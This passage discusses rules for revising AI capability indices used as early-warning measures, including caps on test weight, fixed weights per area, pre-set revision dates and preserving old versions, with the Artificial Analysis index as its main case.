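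A rule written in advance can settle most of the choices that hindsight might otherwise influence. Datamager proposes keeping at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, capping each test at 40% of the measurement, and replacing any test likely to saturate within six months. The Artificial Analysis index already fell short of that standard because only two of its tests were hard enough.

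Saturation is only one reason to revise an index. Datamager forecast that τ³-Banking and SciCode would remain useful past 2028, but Artificial Analysis had removed both by the end of October 2026. A revision rule for an alarm would also have to cover private tests and changes of grader.

A useful compromise is to fix the weight of each area but let its contents change. McGuckin and Ozyildirim note that the US leading index has covered much the same economic concepts throughout its history, although the individual series have changed. An AI index could likewise reserve a quarter of its weight for cyber tests, so that replacing a saturated cyber test would not shift weight to mathematics.

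The timing of revisions matters as much as the rule for making them. Artificial Analysis first waited to revise its index because companies were launching models, then hurried because progress was fast. That is reasonable for a buyer's guide, but in a warning index, revisions timed this way would cluster in the months when an alarm is most likely, and nobody could tell a real acceleration from a change of scale. Setting revision dates in advance avoids this problem, with an exception for correcting outright errors.

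Old versions also have to stay available. Datamager had to recover the earlier Artificial Analysis rankings from the Internet Archive because the firm no longer displays them. Raschka's gallery keeps the last scores from version 4.3.2 next to those from version 5, with the date of each snapshot. If an update fails partway, the gallery's program writes nothing, so old results can't end up under a new date.
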